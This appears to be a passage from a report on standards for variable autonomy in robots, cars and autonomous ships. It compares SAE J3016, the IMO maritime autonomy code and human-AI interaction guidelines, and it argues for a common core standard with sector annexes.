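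Agreeing on what a level of autonomy means does not make that level worth building. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW is removing its Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year. S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with two models. Its analysts blame limited usefulness and regular deactivation, and BMW's head of development said there was too little demand to make Level 3 profitable. A robot guideline that listed shared control as a level could similarly encourage teams to build it where a simpler robot would do.

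The 2021 edition of J3016 defines both remote assistance and remote driving, so the complaint that it contains little about remote staff is partly out of date. Remote assistance is information or advice that helps a driverless vehicle continue its trip, whereas in remote driving a person brakes or steers in real time. In one example, a vehicle stops for a large object, and a remote assistant sees from the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The document avoids the word "teleoperation" because other authors use it inconsistently.

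But these are only definitions, so a Level 4 rating does not show how often a vehicle needs advice, how long it can wait or what it does in the meantime. A company with one agent for every 5 vehicles and another with one for every 43 could both operate at Level 4, but the second would probably cope much worse with a power cut.

A revision of ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) might address some of these criticisms. DIN, the German standards body, lists August 2023 as the start of the work on a project page with the same title. BSI still lists the 2021 version as current but under review.

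Kim, Novakazi and colleagues propose separating what the system can do, and where, from what the person has to do. Experts could use the detailed categories, while the public would see a few clearly named modes. BASt, which developed the levels that J3016 grew out of, already uses the modes "assisted", "automated" and "autonomous" to explain automation to the public. The case for this change rests mainly on a three-hour workshop with seven experts in Europe, and the researchers acknowledge that a clearly better scheme is hard to design.

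### Testing a guideline on the people who would use it

For *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi and colleagues (2019), a team mostly from Microsoft, collected over 150 recommendations for designing AI products, merged them into a shorter list and revised it over several rounds of evaluation. In one round, 49 design practitioners tested the list against 20 popular products, including voice assistants and music recommenders, by looking for places where a product followed or broke each guideline. The final 18 guidelines include making clear what the system can do, explaining why it did something, and making mistakes easy to correct.

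The study showed that practitioners could apply the guidelines to many kinds of product, but it did not test whether products that followed them worked better. A mistake in those products, such as playing a bad song that the listener can skip, is also less serious than a robot collision, which an operator cannot undo.

A well-tested general list can also leave gaps. Three years later, *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) still found no clear guidelines on how software agents and robots should behave when they work with people. Cila drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of cooperation, in which partners commit to a joint activity, respond to each other's actions and support each other's efforts, to develop 11 design considerations phrased as questions. These could help the inspection robot's team plan how the software asks for help, but an assessor could not use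 a question to pass or fail the robot.

Researchers could test guidelines for variable autonomy in much the same way. They could first combine Reinmund and colleagues' eleven guidelines with the requirements in the NASA and Manchester catalogue and remove duplicates. Engineers, operators and safety assessors who had not helped write the list would then apply it to about 20 real robots from several industries. At least two people would independently assess each robot, watching it change its level of autonomy because a manual might omit unannounced changes.

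The researchers would need to check whether the assessors agreed more often than they would by chance. Suppose two assessors judge whether each of 20 robots "selects appropriate triggers". Each answers yes for 16 robots, and they give the same answer for 16. That is 80% agreement, but two people who each said yes 80% of the time at random would agree on 68% of robots (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A common measure called Cohen's kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

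*kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375*

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance. A score of 0.375 would be a reason to rewrite the guideline. "The robot announces every change of level" would probably score much higher, because the assessors could listen for the announcement.

The researchers should then put the same robots through a transfer test. If robots that broke a guideline did as well as those that followed it, the guideline might not be worth the effort of complying. Twenty robots would be too few to detect small effects, and better-funded teams might both follow more guidelines and build better robots. The comparison would still be more informative than asking practitioners whether they liked the list.

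### The rules for autonomous ships

Shipping instead has rules for its own sector. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for ships that operate autonomously or under remote control. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The US took part in discussions from 2018.

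The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. The IMO expects a mandatory version to follow by July 2030 and enter into force in January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). That is four years later than Cain and Orford reported in *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (2022). The plan in 2023 was still to adopt the mandatory code in the first half of 2026, according to a position paper by IACS, the classification societies' association (2023).

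The code has no numbered scale of autonomy. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) instead uses "modes of operation", which depend on whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether anyone is on board. A ship may change mode between phases of a voyage. Its concept of operations should set out the criteria and procedure for each change, along with the following:

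- which functions are autonomous or remotely operated
- which person or software performs each function
- who or what supervises it
- where they are, on board or ashore
- which other systems and people are involved

This is close to the specification for the inspection robot. The plant could use the list almost unchanged, but it would have to add what the software may and may not do in each mode.

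Under the code, a ship that can no longer stay within its approved limits should enter a predefined fallback state that the company has assessed for risk and can test, and it should be able to notify its operators. Approval also depends on staffing. If a control centre approved to operate one ship wants to add a second, the authorities may need to review their original assumptions. A similar rule for robotaxis would have made regulators look at staffing each time a fleet grew.

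However, the code is as vague as the robot guidelines about transfers of control. The person taking over should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation, but the code sets no minimum. A minimum would be hard to choose, because a ship in mid-ocean may have half an hour to spare and one in a harbour only seconds.

Friedman (2026), working from a late draft, argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that the code seems to contradict itself because it defines autonomous operation as needing no human intervention but also requires human oversight. The contradiction is milder under the adopted definition, which applies autonomy to one function under specified conditions, so a ship can steer itself while an officer remains able to override it. The requirement that operators should "always be able and prepared to take over"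 is harder to meet, because they cannot take over a ship with nobody on board when it loses its connection. The ship would then have to rely on its fallback.

Nobody yet knows whether the code makes ships safer. IMO plans to collect experience with the voluntary version before writing the mandatory one, and was due to start work on a framework for doing so in December 2026. Shipping had advantages that robotics lacks, including a single international body, an existing safety convention, and national authorities that already inspect and certify ships. Even so, agreeing on a voluntary code took about eight years.

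### Standards in preparation

Besides the revision of J3016 and IEEE's draft on human studies, standards bodies have started work on humanoid robots. In 2025, an ISO group that included people from the robot makers Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics was drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. In a report that year, an IEEE study group on humanoids recommended work on classification, stability and interaction with people.

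A general fallback rule for robots that lose their operator is difficult to write because some robots need power to balance. Requiring every robot to cut power to its motors would suit the inspection robot, which would stop, but it would make a walking robot fall, possibly onto someone.

Different groups write these documents, so it is unsurprising that their vocabularies differ. SAE relies on volunteer engineers and technical experts who under its procedures act as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers. At IMO, governments make the decisions and industry bodies take part as observers.

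"Fallback", for example, means different things in J3016 and the maritime code. In J3016, a driver performs the fallback by taking the wheel when a Level 3 system issues a request to take over. In the maritime code, a fallback state is a predefined condition that the ship enters when it cannot stay within its limits, and a person who takes control performs an override. If the plant ordered a robot with "a tested fallback", a supplier used to cars might test how well operators take over, while one used to ships might test what the robot does by itself, and both could honestly report a pass.

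### One guideline, a common core or separate rules

There are three main ways to organise guidance for variable autonomy.

| | One general guideline | Common core with sector annexes | Separate sector rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparing robots from different sectors** | Possible, but only on general points | Possible for everything in the core | Difficult |
| **Fit to each sector's risks** | Poor | Good, once the annexes exist | Good |
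| **Cost for suppliers in several sectors** | Lowest | Moderate | Highest |
| **Most likely failure** | It becomes too vague to test | Nobody finishes the annexes | The same words mean different things |

One general guideline would have to cover a wide range of machines. Araiza-Illan and colleagues point out in their roadmap that "robot" has no universally agreed definition and that some robots use no AI. Advice that suits a feeding aid, a cargo ship and a bomb-disposal robot will probably be as general as "match initiative to context".

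Mavridou and colleagues found that most of the requirements they tested fitted the same categories whatever field they came from, which suggests that a common core is possible. But requirements in the same category can still conflict. For example, one rule may say that a robot must stop when it loses its signal and another that it must keep moving, although both are about recovering from failure.

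A core could also make certification cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier sells the same robot in four sectors and each assessment costs €100,000, or €400,000 in total under separate rules. If 60% of each assessment covers matters in the core, and every sector accepts the same result for that part, the supplier pays €60,000 once and €40,000 four times, or €220,000. If the core covers only 20%, the total is €340,000. The saving depends on how much the sectors share and on whether their regulators accept each other's results. A supplier that sells to one sector saves nothing, and pays more if the core includes requirements that its sector does not need.

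Standardising too early is risky. If a committee fixed a warning time for transfers now, it would be relying on small studies with few professional operators, and suppliers might treat the number as proven. Laws can make such choices harder to change. The House bill ties the meaning of "Level 4" to the April 2021 edition of J3016, so a later edition would not automatically change the law. For its broader definition of automated driving, the bill lets the Secretary of Transportation adopt later editions, which is more flexible but still requires a decision.

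Whichever option the sectors choose, suppliers could meet the wording of a guideline without meeting its purpose. For example, a supplier could satisfy a core requirement that "the operator can override the software" by providing a button, even if the button doesn't help operators take over correctly. Requiring operators to take over correctly in a staged test would make the supplier show that it does. However, tests cost more than checklists, and a small company might decide not to sell the robot.

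A small core guideline with sector annexes seems best. The core should cover what is useful mainly because everyone does it the same way, such as the terms, the signals that show who is in control, the contents of the log and the methods for testing a transfer of control.

Agreement is much less valuable in itself for warning times, permitted delays and stopping places, because these depend on the machine and the site. They belong in the annexes, with the evidence for each figure and a review date. Where there is too little evidence, an annex could require the supplier to measure and publish its own figure.

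Sectors would not all have to agree at once. SAE adapted J3016 from one institute's levels of driving automation, and others then matched it. Similarly, a few nuclear operators could put the same definitions, log format and transfer test in their next orders for inspection robots. Suppliers would have a commercial reason to comply, and the operators could compare the results before asking a standards body to adopt the requirements.
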